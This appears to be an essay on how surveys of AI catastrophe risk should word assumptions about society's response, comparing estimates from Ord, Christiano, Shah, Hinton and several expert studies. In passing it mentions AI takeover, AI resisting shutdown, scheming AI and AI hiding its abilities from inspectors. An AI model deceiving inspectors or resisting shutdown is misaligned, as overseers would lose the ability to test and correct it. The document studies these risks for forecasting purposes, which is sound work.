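| They do not | 22% | 0.10% |

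The concerned group's median falls considerably when its members assume a pause, but it remains 100 times the sceptics'. With regulation it is 180 times as high. The groups did not differ much about how likely these responses were, either. The median chance of the US policies was 36% among the concerned participants and 50% among the sceptics. By the law of total probability, the concerned group's figures for the two cases combine to a risk of about 24%. Replacing their 36% with the sceptics' 50% lowers it only to about 23%. (Medians from different people need not fit together exactly, so this is a rough calculation.)

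The groups differed more on a separate question, which asked how likely people were to develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, whether because of coordinated decisions, high costs or some other cause. The sceptics' median answer was 20%, and the concerned group's was 4%. This difference can explain only a little of the more than hundredfold gap between the groups' risk estimates, because even if all those futures were perfectly safe, a 20% chance of non-deployment could remove only a fifth of the risk.

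Rosenberg and colleagues also estimated how much learning the answer to each question would change disagreement. They paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and calculated how far apart each pair could expect to be afterwards. For the median pair, learning whether the US had adopted five of the policies would reduce disagreement by 0.05%, while learning whether there had been a pause would increase it by about 1.5%. A quicker version of the policy question, which required only four policies, would increase it by about 7%. With 11 people in each group, the difference between the two policy questions may be mostly noise. These figures measure what people would learn from an event, not why they disagree today, so they can't be read as shares of the present gap.

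These results make it unlikely that differing assumptions about society's response explain most of the difference between 0.12% and 20%, but a smaller effect is still possible. Each question specified a single event by 2030 and did not cover the following 70 years, when a sceptic might still expect society to step in. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on the forecasts about the pause.

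Stating society's response in the question did not give every participant the same task, either. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants told to assume new regulation could estimate only the regulation's effect, or could also consider what its adoption suggested about the state of AI. They believe most did the latter. They also found that concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts, although some of them cut their forecasts substantially when policymakers began paying attention. People may not predict well how much a response would change their own estimate.

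A participant's view of the danger can also affect how they read a question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system defying a powerful government, while someone who doubts it may picture an incident that only technically meets the criteria. The two would then seem to disagree about what the event implied, even if they would react identically to the same event. Similarly, one person might take "the government regulates AI" to mean a strict licensing system and another might take it to mean a reporting form.

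### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some respondents a plain question about AI catastrophe and others the same question with one added sentence about what society does. The large researcher surveys varied the cause and the time limit, but not the assumed response. The Harvard event in March 2026 added a sentence about society's response for everyone.

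The closest thing to a test is a pair of questions in the August 2020 survey. The organisers left these questions out of their published summary, but one organiser gave the results in an online discussion of the May 2021 survey. Respondents put the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. The other question asked them to assume that AI safety and governance would receive no further money or work from people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or the rationality community, three overlapping movements with a strong interest in AI risk, and that nothing else important would change. Under that assumption, the median rose to 25% and the mean to 32%.

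If all respondents had answered the first question as though nobody would do any more to reduce the risk, removing the community's safety work would not have changed their answers. The rise suggests that many had been counting on that work, and that their first answers were therefore at least partly all-things-considered estimates. But the same people answered both questions, and a second question that differs only by removing safety work is likely to prompt a higher number. The second question also removed only one community's efforts and left governments, companies and everyone else free to respond. A respondent could have included the community's work in the first answer and still have forgotten about regulation.

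## Should respondents give one figure without new intervention and another with everything considered?

Asking for both figures is usually worthwhile, provided the question explains each one. Respondents then don't have to guess which figure the organisers want, and readers know which one they are reading. But two figures still hide some disagreements, and the usual labels, "business as usual" and "all things considered", each have more than one meaning.

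### Ord's one in six and one in three

The philosopher Toby Ord gave both figures in an interview about *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*). He put the chance that humanity loses its long-term potential this century at one in six, but said this was "not a business as usual estimate". His best guess was about one in three if people carried on mostly ignoring the risks. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thought people would probably remove one bullet, and could remove basically both if they made a serious effort.

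The comparison implies a third figure, close to zero, for the risk that would remain after the best response. Ord suggested that one in three might be the right headline figure, because people could eliminate roughly that much risk.

These figures cover every threat in the book, including asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Ord's figure for AI alone was one in ten, which also allowed for a response. He combined a 50% chance that somebody creates something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He gives no business-as-usual figure for AI in the interview, and doubling the one in ten would be a guess. If the separate risks add up and none is lower under business as usual, the business-as-usual figure for AI could be from 10% (if the whole increase came from other threats) to about 27% (if it all came from AI).

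Ord expected society to respond because he thought the danger would become hard to miss. AI and engineered pandemics were his two largest specific risks, and he didn't expect either to strike within a year. He expected people to see unmistakable signs of these technologies' power as they matured, and to live through near misses. He also hoped that those who were already worried would persuade others sooner by talking about the loss of everything people value instead of tiny probabilities multiplied by huge numbers of lives. These reasons explain why he expected some response, but not why it should halve the risk. The halving was a best guess, and it would be too optimistic if the near misses never came.

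Ord still preferred the one in six for his book, *The Precipice*. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether business as usual meant continuing roughly what people do now, as opposed to doing nothing. Ord agreed, but said the idea was hard to define, since it could mean that present trends stay at the same level or that they continue on the same path. A plain forecast avoids this problem because it is "just what a probability normally means", a best guess of the chance that something happens. He conceded that making such a forecast is also difficult, because it has to allow for whether people follow the forecaster's own advice. He added in the book that business-as-usual estimates would have been misleading because they overstate the actual chance of catastrophe.

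These are good reasons to ask for a forecast with everything considered, but weaker reasons to leave out the figure without new intervention, which misleads only if somebody mistakes it for a forecast. The case for asking for both assumes that the figures differ enough to matter, that nobody can work out one from the other, that people need them for different decisions, and that respondents can understand what each question means.

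### Do the figures differ by enough to matter?

Ord's figures differ by a factor of two, and Paul Christiano's differed by slightly more in 2023. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, allowing for realistic efforts to avoid it, and suggested 50% if there were no policy effort.

A sceptic could object that such rough numbers can't support a comparison. Ord warned that each estimate in his book could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) thought even that margin surprisingly narrow. Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

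Much of what Ord could be wrong about, such as how hard it is to control a machine smarter than people, affects both of his figures, so the objection is weaker than it would be if their errors were unrelated. If the danger is a third of what he thinks, the figures fall to about one in nine and one in eighteen, and the expected response still halves the risk. Day-to-day variation in people's answers is a bigger problem. If a survey collected one figure in March and the other in April, the difference might reflect little except a change of mood, so a survey should ask for both in the same sitting.

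Some respondents will give two nearly equal figures. This is also useful to know, because it means they expect new precautions to make little difference.

### What one figure hides, and what two still hide

As an earlier example showed, two people can give the same forecast while disagreeing about both the technology and society. The table gives a similar invented example.

| | Person A | Person B |
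|---|---|---|
| Risk with no new response | 60% | 18% |
| Risk with a strong response | 5% | 8% |
| Chance of a strong response | 80% | 20% |
| All-things-considered figure | 16% | 16% |

A survey that also asked for the no-new-intervention figure would reveal the difference, because A would say 60% and B 18%. A evidently expects society's response to remove 44 percentage points of risk, while B expects it to remove 2.

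The gap between the figures has a simple formula. Write N for the risk with no new response, S for the risk with a strong response, q for the chance of a strong response and F for the forecast. By the law of total probability, F = qS + (1 − q)N, and rearranging gives

N − F = q × (N − S).

The gap is the chance of a response multiplied by how much the response would reduce the risk. Person A's gap is 0.80 × 55 = 44 points. A third person might be certain that a response will come and expect it to cut the risk from 60% to 16%. This person would give the same two figures as A, despite being more confident that politicians will act and expecting their action to help less.

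Two figures therefore can't show whether someone gives a high probability because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe or because they think it can but won't. Some critics of single estimates are most concerned about this distinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws the distinction and calls it defeatist to assign one probability instead of several that each assume a different response. If the public hears that the world won't prevent a catastrophe and takes this to mean that it can't, people may give up on preventing a disaster that they could have avoided.

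Suppose a fatalist puts the risk at 80% with no new response and 75% with a strong one, and is sure a strong one is coming. The fatalist's overall forecast is then 75%. A cynic also puts the risk at 80% with no new response, but thinks a strong response would cut it to 5% and has only a one-in-fifteen chance of happening. That chance of a 75-point reduction lowers the cynic's overall forecast by 5 points, also to 75%. Both would answer 80% and 75%, although the cynic has far more reason than the fatalist to campaign for a response.

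The survey could distinguish the fatalist from the cynic by also asking for the risk if a strong response happens. The fatalist would say 75% and the cynic 5%. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* similarly proposed attaching risk figures to the present course, a wiser one and a worse one. A researcher who has N, F and S can calculate the implied chance of a response by dividing N − F by N − S, but only if the three answers use the same definition of the response.

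### Which decisions need which figure?

The minister in the earlier example needed the risk with and without a response, while the insurer needed the forecast. Using the wrong figure can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a legislator who shares Person A's beliefs sees the 16% forecast, finds it tolerable and votes against a new licensing law. The risk is that low only because A expects measures of that kind to pass, and it rises to 60% if they all fail.

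A city would make the opposite mistake if it planned its emergency food stores around the 60%. It would be preparing for a world with no new response, which Person A thinks has only a one-in-five chance of happening.

Neither figure shows how much a little extra effort would reduce the risk. A charity choosing between two research grants wants to know how much each additional project would lower it, and the first projects may achieve far more than later ones.

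Members of the public often see a single number without being told which decision it suits. In September 2026, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction, and they saw odds of 10%, 20% or more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called these odds chilling if taken at face value. But as with Hubinger's estimate, it is hard to say what taking them at face value would mean.

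A drawback of publishing two figures is that newspapers could put the larger one in the headline and leave out its condition. But news reports and abstracts already leave out the conditions on single figures, and if a second, clearly labelled figure exists, a reader who suspects this has happened can look it up.

### What does "no new intervention" mean?

The most doubtful of the four premises is that respondents can understand the question. "No new intervention" can describe at least four different futures. To see how much they differ, suppose that AI companies employ 1,000 safety testers, the number has been growing by 20% a year, and 300 of the testers belong to a community especially worried about extinction.

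| Meaning | What happens to precautions | Safety testers after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Existing precautions stop | None |
| Today's measures frozen | Precautions stay as they are | 1,000 |
| Today's trend continued | Precautions keep growing at the recent rate | About 6,200 |
| No extra effort from one community | That community's contribution stays as it is, and everyone else does what they would have done | 300, plus however many other people companies hire |

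Ord used more than one of these. In *The Precipice*, business as usual meant that concern and resources stay at today's levels, which is the frozen version. In the interview, he accepted Koehler's description of present efforts "extrapolated into the future", which is closer to a continuing trend. The no-new-intervention figure defined at the start is based on precautions staying as they are on a stated date, and a question can make this clear by listing those precautions.

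Christiano's 50% estimate assumed no policy effort, but it left companies free to solve the problem because they wanted a good product or their staff were worried. He raised the figure to perhaps 80–90% if nobody ever made an effort of any kind, provided nothing else went wrong first. He called the ambiguity about which efforts to exclude "pretty serious" and doubted that a world with no effort at all was fully coherent. That doubt seems right, since a company that made no attempt to control its AI would have trouble selling it.

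Christiano was replying to a reader who put the risk above 95% if society did not change radically. The reader later explained that this condition allowed for new policies but assumed that whatever people tried would be insufficient. That assumption makes a high estimate almost unavoidable, because measures that fail to prevent a catastrophe are insufficient by definition. A condition should describe what people do and leave the respondent to judge whether those actions would work.

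#### Karnofsky's minimal-dignity future

Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a "minimal-dignity" future that fits the last row of the table. He assumed that the communities and research fields focused on existential risk from misaligned AI (AI with goals that its developers did not intend) would see essentially no growth in size or influence and would produce no highly surprising insights. He still thought the chance of avoiding an AI takeover was above 10%. This is a lower limit, so it is compatible with a takeover risk of almost 90% or of much less.

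This future still includes a good deal of safety work. Karnofsky imagined companies testing their systems aggressively, partly to avoid lawsuits, and training some AI systems to watch for dangerous behaviour in others. He thought that once roughly human-level AI existed, a decisive demonstration of danger might persuade governments to enforce strict standards. Respondents who took "no new intervention" to mean that safety measures stay as they are today would have to exclude all of this, so their figures would not be comparable with his even if they agreed with him about the technology.

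Karnofsky also took seriously the possibility that new safety standards would backfire by slowing careful companies and letting careless ones overtake them. Someone who expects this, or who expects companies to abandon precautions they take now, could reasonably give a higher figure with everything considered than without new intervention. Survey organisers should not discard such answers as mistakes.

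#### Shah's estimate without additional intervention

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a more definite number in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Asya Bergal asked him for the probability that things go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah hesitated between 80% and 90% and settled on roughly 90%, which implies a risk of about 10%.

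The published summary is more specific than the question. It gives a 90% chance that AI will not cause extinction by working against humans, even without additional intervention from "current longtermists", people who give great moral weight to the long-run future. Shah later agreed that this was the best of the descriptions in circulation. This wording excludes much less than "no intervention" suggests. Two of his main reasons for optimism were that AI researchers would fix safety problems as they appeared and that the institutions building AI would be careful because extinction would be just as bad for them. His 10% estimate of the risk therefore allows for a substantial societal response from people other than current longtermists.

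Shah then compared his estimate of one in ten with Ord's, which rises from one in ten to one in five if somebody builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century. Ord's estimate took the work of longtermists into account, and Shah's did not. Supposing that this work would halve the risk, Shah put his own forecast at about one in twenty, which is a quarter of Ord's one in five, rather than half.

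Shah also guessed that the risk would be one in 25 or one in 30 if longtermists made a surprisingly large effort. By his estimates, the effort he already expected lowers the risk by five percentage points, and a great deal more effort lowers it by only another one or two. If the additional work were very successful, not just plentiful, he could imagine a risk of one in 1,000. He called the one in twenty "very made up", and later raised both his main estimates by four or five points after thinking more about sudden jumps in AI ability. His numbers are most useful for showing how much an estimate can depend on whether the condition specifies effort or success.

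According to Shah, Ord liked the phrase "without action from longtermists" when they spoke in person. The phrase identifies whose action is excluded, and it suits a funder who wants to know what that community achieves. It works less well in a survey of AI researchers, many of whom would not know who counts as a longtermist. For a general survey, asking respondents to assume that measures stay as they were on a stated date is easier to explain and leaves them less to guess.

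### The other meaning of "all things considered"

The all-things-considered figure discussed so far allows for everything society might do. Some forecasters use the same phrase for a belief that takes other people's views into account. *Independent impression*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, contrasts such a belief with an "independent impression", which a person forms without deferring to others. The person can use other people's arguments, but gives no weight to the mere fact that they hold a view. According to the entry's references, the concept dates from a blog discussion in April 2008.

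Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that led to modern AI, has given a figure of each kind. In June 2024 he said he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He considered 10–20% plausible after taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew.

Hinton's two figures differ because of how much weight he gives to his colleagues' views, but they have since circulated separately. If Anyone Builds It quotes only the one above 50%. TechSpot quotes him as putting the chance that AI systems will take over at 10 to 20 percent and calling it "just a wild guess", without mentioning other people's opinions. A reader who saw both might think that he had changed his mind, or that the higher figure assumed no new precautions and the lower one counted them. Neither figure comes with a stated assumption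 about society's response.

The two distinctions are independent of each other, so a complete description of an estimate has to cover both.

| Estimate | New societal response | Other people's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, one in three (all risks) | Left out | Not stated |
| Ord, one in six (all risks) | Counted | Not stated |
| Shah, about 10% | Counted, except extra work by longtermists | Left out |
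| Hinton, more than 50% | Not stated | Left out |
| Hinton, 10–20% | Not stated | Counted |

A survey can avoid the confusion by not relying on the phrase "all things considered". The forecast should come with instructions to allow for anything that governments, AI companies or the public might do, and to give one's own view without moving it towards other people's estimates. The question about no new intervention needs the second instruction too. Otherwise, the gap between the two answers could reflect both Hinton's kind of adjustment and Ord's.

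Asking for people's own views also preserves information about how much they disagree. Suppose five respondents privately believe the risk is 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, for an average of 25%. If each moves halfway towards that average before answering, the average stays the same but the range shrinks from 45 percentage points to 22.5, which understates their disagreement. If they move towards a famous colleague's estimate instead, the average shifts as well.

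Other people's opinions can still improve a forecast, since those people may know something the respondent doesn't. A panel can use these opinions by recording its members' figures before and after they compare answers. It should keep the assumption about society's response the same in both rounds, so that a change in someone's answer can't come from a change in the question.

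## How exactly should the assumed response be written into the question?

A response clause is the part of a question that tells respondents what to assume about society's reaction. A good one specifies which people act, what they do and when they start, and leaves respondents to judge how much it would help. Most published clauses are much less specific, partly for good reasons. A detailed clause takes longer to read, its numbers can influence the answers, and the future it describes is less likely to happen.

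### Two scenarios of one sentence each

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to estimate the same risks under two scenarios. They used the Delphi method, in which an anonymous panel revises its answers over several rounds. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

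In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In the Pragmatic Mitigations scenario, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Neither definition includes more detail than this.

The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each risk and scenario, the expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by late 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 15 points on catastrophic was giving a 15% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues then averaged these chances across the experts.

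"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the results aren't comparable with estimates of extinction risk. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, that alone would count as catastrophic.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
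|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI abilities that could cause mass harm, through misuse or accident) | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing and releasing unsafe systems) | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None fell below 5%.

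The drop from 18 risks to five makes the underlying changes look larger than they are. A risk that fell from 11% to 9% would leave the list, while power centralisation fell seven percentage points and stayed on it. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it.

Average severity fell for all 24 risks, which isn't surprising because the scenarios' names show which should have the lower figures. One expert rating the risk of relying on AI too much noticed that the two scenarios differed by about five percentage points and wondered how much of this came from a bias towards round numbers.

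Two of the risks are hard to separate from the scenarios. "Governance failure" means rules and oversight that don't keep up with AI, and "competitive dynamics" means a race in which safety suffers. An expert who assumes that governments and companies are making sensible efforts has already assumed away part of both. This may help explain why competitive dynamics fell by more than half while the other four risks in the table fell by less than half. Saeri and colleagues suggest other reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or a higher figure may have more room to fall. The study's results can't show which of these explanations is right.

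### What the experts pictured

Saeri and colleagues kept the definitions short on purpose. They worried that a more specific description, such as spending a given percentage of GDP, would anchor respondents, pulling their answers towards the number even if they had little idea what it meant in practice. A detailed scenario would also have contained policy assumptions that some experts might reasonably reject. But with no description, some experts would have imagined the best policies and others the worst. The team tested the survey on six experts, who thought aloud as they completed it. The experts took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic near-term steps, as the team intended.

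Even so, Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may have imagined different policies, which adds noise to the comparison between the scenarios. The comments in their supplement suggest that the experts did.

| Risk the expert was rating | What the expert counted as pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|
| AI misalignment | Ways to detect scheming AI; slower AI progress; government measures to force basic security on AI companies |
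| Dangerous capabilities | Controls on computing power; compulsory tests before release; incident reporting |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | AI tools in the hands of all sides, until they roughly balance one another |
| Loss of human agency | Labels that show where content came from; takedowns; screens that offer users a choice |
| Power centralisation | Safety measures, but not competition law |

These experts were rating different risks, so some variety is natural. But the first two risks are closely related, and only the first expert mentioned slower AI progress, expecting it to account for much of the reduction in risk. Another expert, also writing about power centralisation, thought that "small scale pragmatic tinkering" was unlikely to solve the problem. Such tinkering is a very different response from a slowdown of the whole field. Saeri and colleagues chose the excerpts partly because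 they differed, so we can't tell from the comments how many experts had such different policies in mind.

The differences may also bias the comparison between risks, which was the purpose of the study. Random differences largely cancel out when a study averages many people's answers, but these may not, because different groups of experts rated different risks and the groups may have pictured different policies. If specialists in misalignment tend to imagine stronger policies than specialists in power centralisation do, misalignment will look easier to reduce even if it isn't.

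One expert objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that the nuclear industry doesn't cut costs on safety and that AI needs a similar approach. The term also comes close to assuming that the response works, because a measure that achieves nothing isn't cost-effective.

An expert on false information seems not to have accepted the scenario. The expert saw "no realistic chance" that states would create strong enough incentives against false information, and asked why companies would then act. This answer addresses whether mitigations will happen, but the question was about what would follow if they did.

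The business-as-usual definition has gaps too. AI companies already test new models, so testing next year's model could count as either an existing practice or an additional mitigation. The definition also excludes only measures specific to AI, so it allows a government to pass strict new laws on who may order synthetic DNA, even though these might prevent an AI-assisted epidemic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, presents the business-as-usual results as what experts expect "under current trajectories". That phrase could mean that a trend continues, whereas the definition suggests that precautions stay as they are.

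### Why the two scenarios give no forecast

The study doesn't provide an all-things-considered figure, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely either scenario was. For dangerous capabilities, suppose that pragmatic mitigations have a 30% chance and business as usual has a 70% chance. The law of total probability then gives

0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 21.5% = 18.65%, or about 19%.

If the chances are reversed, the forecast is about 15%. Quoting the midpoint, 17%, in effect gives each scenario a 50% chance, and no expert in the study made that political forecast.

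Asking for those chances wouldn't have been enough, because the two scenarios don't cover every possible future. Governments might go well beyond pragmatic measures and halt development, or companies might drop precautions they take now. Experts' overall forecast could be below 12% if they thought a halt was likely and effective, or above 21.5% if they expected companies to drop their precautions.

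### A study that named its safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower risk and specifies the safeguards. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

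They then asked participants to assume that AI had enabled a given share of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and to say how two sets of safeguards would change the risk. The first set required AI companies to keep the weights of their leading models private (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it). It also required them to protect the models against "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Under the second set, major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

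| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

By these medians, the safeguards remove about 90% of the increase in risk. A legislator can act on this more easily than on the Delphi result, because a requirement that companies screen DNA orders is specific enough to write into a bill, unlike "pragmatic mitigations".

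The three figures still need care. The baseline already allows for any safeguards that experts expected by 2028, so it isn't a no-new-intervention figure. The 1.25% assumes the new ability but, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, nothing about safeguards, so experts may have allowed for some of those as well. If they gave the full set a 20% chance, the risk without it would be

(1.25% − 0.20 × 0.4%) ÷ 0.80 = 1.46%,

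and the safeguards would reduce the risk by more than the published figures suggest.

The Institute's list of key findings also omits part of the condition. It includes protection against jailbreaking and the screening of orders, but not the requirement to keep weights private. That requirement may be the hardest part of the package to get through a legislature, because it would stop companies from releasing their leading models openly.

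One advantage of a concrete condition is that people can check whether it has been met. Williams and colleagues also asked experts about the risk if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and the median answer was 1.5%. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the condition had been "AI becomes good at virology", people could have disagreed about whether it had been met.

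A baseline can also go out of date quickly. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a later survey that asked 77 superforecasters and experts about an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, a slightly broader event than in the earlier study. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the results of a laboratory trial, in which 5.2% of novices with access to AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, although the question hadn't changed. Readers therefore need to know the date of a baseline and what respondents had learned by then.

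The Delphi and biorisk studies had different subjects and respondents, so comparing them can't show that more specific wording produces better answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) includes a small direct test, but with AI models playing the experts. In one task, the information sheet listed a payment rate of 30% and an amount of $550,000 when someone paid. The task was about the amount in cases where someone paid, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks, paid or not. They stopped making this mistake once the question stated the condition explicitly. People may misread questions differently from AI models, but a respondent who gives an overall forecast when asked to assume a response has made much the same mistake.

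### What a clause has to settle

These studies suggest six things that a response clause should specify.

| Element | What to specify | What respondents may imagine otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Which governments or companies act | One cautious country, or the whole world |
| Measure | What they do | A reporting form, or a ban |
| Start date | When the measure begins and how long it lasts | Next year, or only after a disaster |
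| Strictness | Which systems it covers and what happens to those that fail | A warning, or a refusal to allow the system |
| Compliance | How far people obey | Full obedience, or secret projects |
| Existing trends | What happens to today's precautions | They lapse, stay as they are or keep growing |

A vague clause might be:

> Assume that governments regulate advanced AI.

A more precise one might be:

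> Assume that from 1 January 2028 the United States, China and the European Union require a government licence for every AI model that costs more than $100 million to train. Before anyone uses such a model, including the developer's own staff, government inspectors test whether it can help people make biological weapons, break into secure computer systems or resist shutdown. If it can, they refuse the licence and nobody may use the model. Apart from occasional minor breaches, developers obey these rules until the end of the period in question. Otherwise, laws and companies' safety practices stay as they were on 1 December 2026.

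The vague clause would let one respondent picture a reporting form and another a licence. The precise clause rules out the form.

The precise clause specifies that inspectors test the models, but not that the tests work. A respondent who thinks an AI system could hide its abilities from inspectors can still give a high figure. The clause also places no limits on developers in other countries, and respondents should take that into account.

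The $100 million threshold is a weak point because training may become cheaper. A model that costs $200 million to train in 2028 might cost $20 million a few years later and no longer need a licence. Some respondents would notice this and raise their estimates, while others would assume that the rule still covered the most capable models. The clause could specify that governments lower the threshold as costs fall.

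### Does the start of a law that has already passed count?

New York's RAISE Act shows that the final sentence of the precise clause is less simple than it looks. The Act has passed but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that it will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

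On 1 December 2026, the Act was law but developers didn't have to obey it yet. If "laws stay as they were" refers to the laws that New York had passed, the Act takes effect on schedule. If it refers to the rules that companies had to follow on that day, respondents have to imagine that the Act never takes effect. The clause also freezes companies' safety practices, and a company that starts reporting incidents within 72 hours in January has changed its practices. On the first reading, respondents therefore have to assume both that the Act takes effect and that companies don't change their practices to comply with it.

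It makes more sense to treat the Act as an existing precaution. New York has already made the decision, and someone who wants to know what further action would achieve needs a baseline that includes past decisions. The main objection is that legislators sometimes delay, weaken or repeal a law before it starts. That would matter in a forecast, but a no-new-intervention question can simply tell respondents to assume that it doesn't happen. The last sentence of the clause could become:

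> Otherwise, laws passed by 1 December 2026 take effect on schedule and stay in force, and companies obey them. Each company gives every new model the same safety tests it gave its latest model as of that date. Nobody adds any other precautions or drops existing ones.

Under this wording, the RAISE Act taking effect doesn't count as new intervention. It would count if New York later raised the fines, or if a company decided to report incidents within 24 hours. The second sentence also settles whether testing next year's model counts as an additional mitigation. Removing the licensing rules and the word "otherwise" would turn the three sentences into a no-new-intervention clause.

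The RAISE Act would probably change few people's estimates of catastrophe, because it requires developers to publish and report information but not to stop doing anything. A licensing law that was waiting to take effect could change them a great deal. The date also matters if a survey runs for several weeks. If the question gives no date, someone answering in January 2027 will count the Act as an existing practice, but someone answering in December 2026 may not. The Delphi study's definition of business as usual gave no date, although the study ran for three months.

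### What the detail costs

The numbers in a clause can act as anchors, as Saeri and colleagues feared, and respondents may also misjudge how much they represent. Spending 0.1% of GDP on AI safety sounds tiny, but in a $30 trillion economy it would be $30 billion a year, which sounds huge. Percentages are probably more likely to act as anchors, because the answer is itself a percentage. A clause can avoid some of these problems by describing an action, such as inspecting every new model, without giving a budget.

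Each added detail also makes the scenario less likely. Suppose each of the six elements has an 80% chance of turning out as described, given that the ones before it did. The chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, and the answer applies only if they do. If respondents find the scenario too unlikely to take seriously, they may answer about a future they find more believable.

A looser condition is more likely to come true, but it covers a wider range of futures. For example, the 2023 project with AI sceptics and concerned participants asked about the risk if the US government adopted at least five of 12 listed policies. Any of 3,302 combinations of policies would satisfy this condition, and some would restrict developers far more than others.

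The most obvious drawback of the precise clause is its length, about 100 words compared with six for the vague one. Saeri and colleagues had good reason to be brief, because their experts had to consider up to 24 risks under both scenarios and then answer questions about who was vulnerable and who was responsible. A survey with one or two questions about catastrophe has room for a longer clause, especially if respondents need to read it only once.

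Even a long description can leave out something important, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found. In this panel, the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys experts about AI progress. One question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. The description of slow progress alone was more than 300 words long. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, but AI rarely solves difficult research problems.

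In November 2025, a critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, leaving no option for people who expected less. One of the panel's researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the scenario that matched best, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Adding more scenarios would have made the survey longer, which can make answers worse. The researcher also mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true, so even after reading more than 300 words, people disagreed about whether it described the future or the present.

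Asking for the best match solves a problem that the Delphi study had, because every possible future then belongs to one of the three scenarios and the scenarios' probabilities can add up to 100%. But "slow progress" then means any future closer to that description than to the other two, and many such futures will differ from it in important ways.

The question asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the Institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Someone who saw a 60% chance of progress so dramatic that every member would choose "rapid" could reasonably answer 60%, as the average over possible outcomes, or 100%, as the single most likely result. After the criticism, the Institute reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of members to choose rapid progress.

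The main difficulty with using these scenarios in a question about catastrophe is that they don't specify why progress is slow. Respondents were told to consider what AI can do, not how widely people use it, because regulation or social norms might keep people from using it. A law against AI doctors would therefore not count as slow progress. But a limit on training new models could, because it would hold back AI's abilities, and the scenario doesn't exclude it.

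"Slow progress" can therefore mean that researchers run into technical problems or that governments restrict the technology, and the risk may differ between the two. If governments lifted their limit, progress could resume quickly, whereas changing the law wouldn't remove a technical obstacle. But governments that can enforce a limit may also be better at dealing with other dangers. A question that assumes slow progress should specify the cause, for example by adding "although no government restricts the training of AI models".

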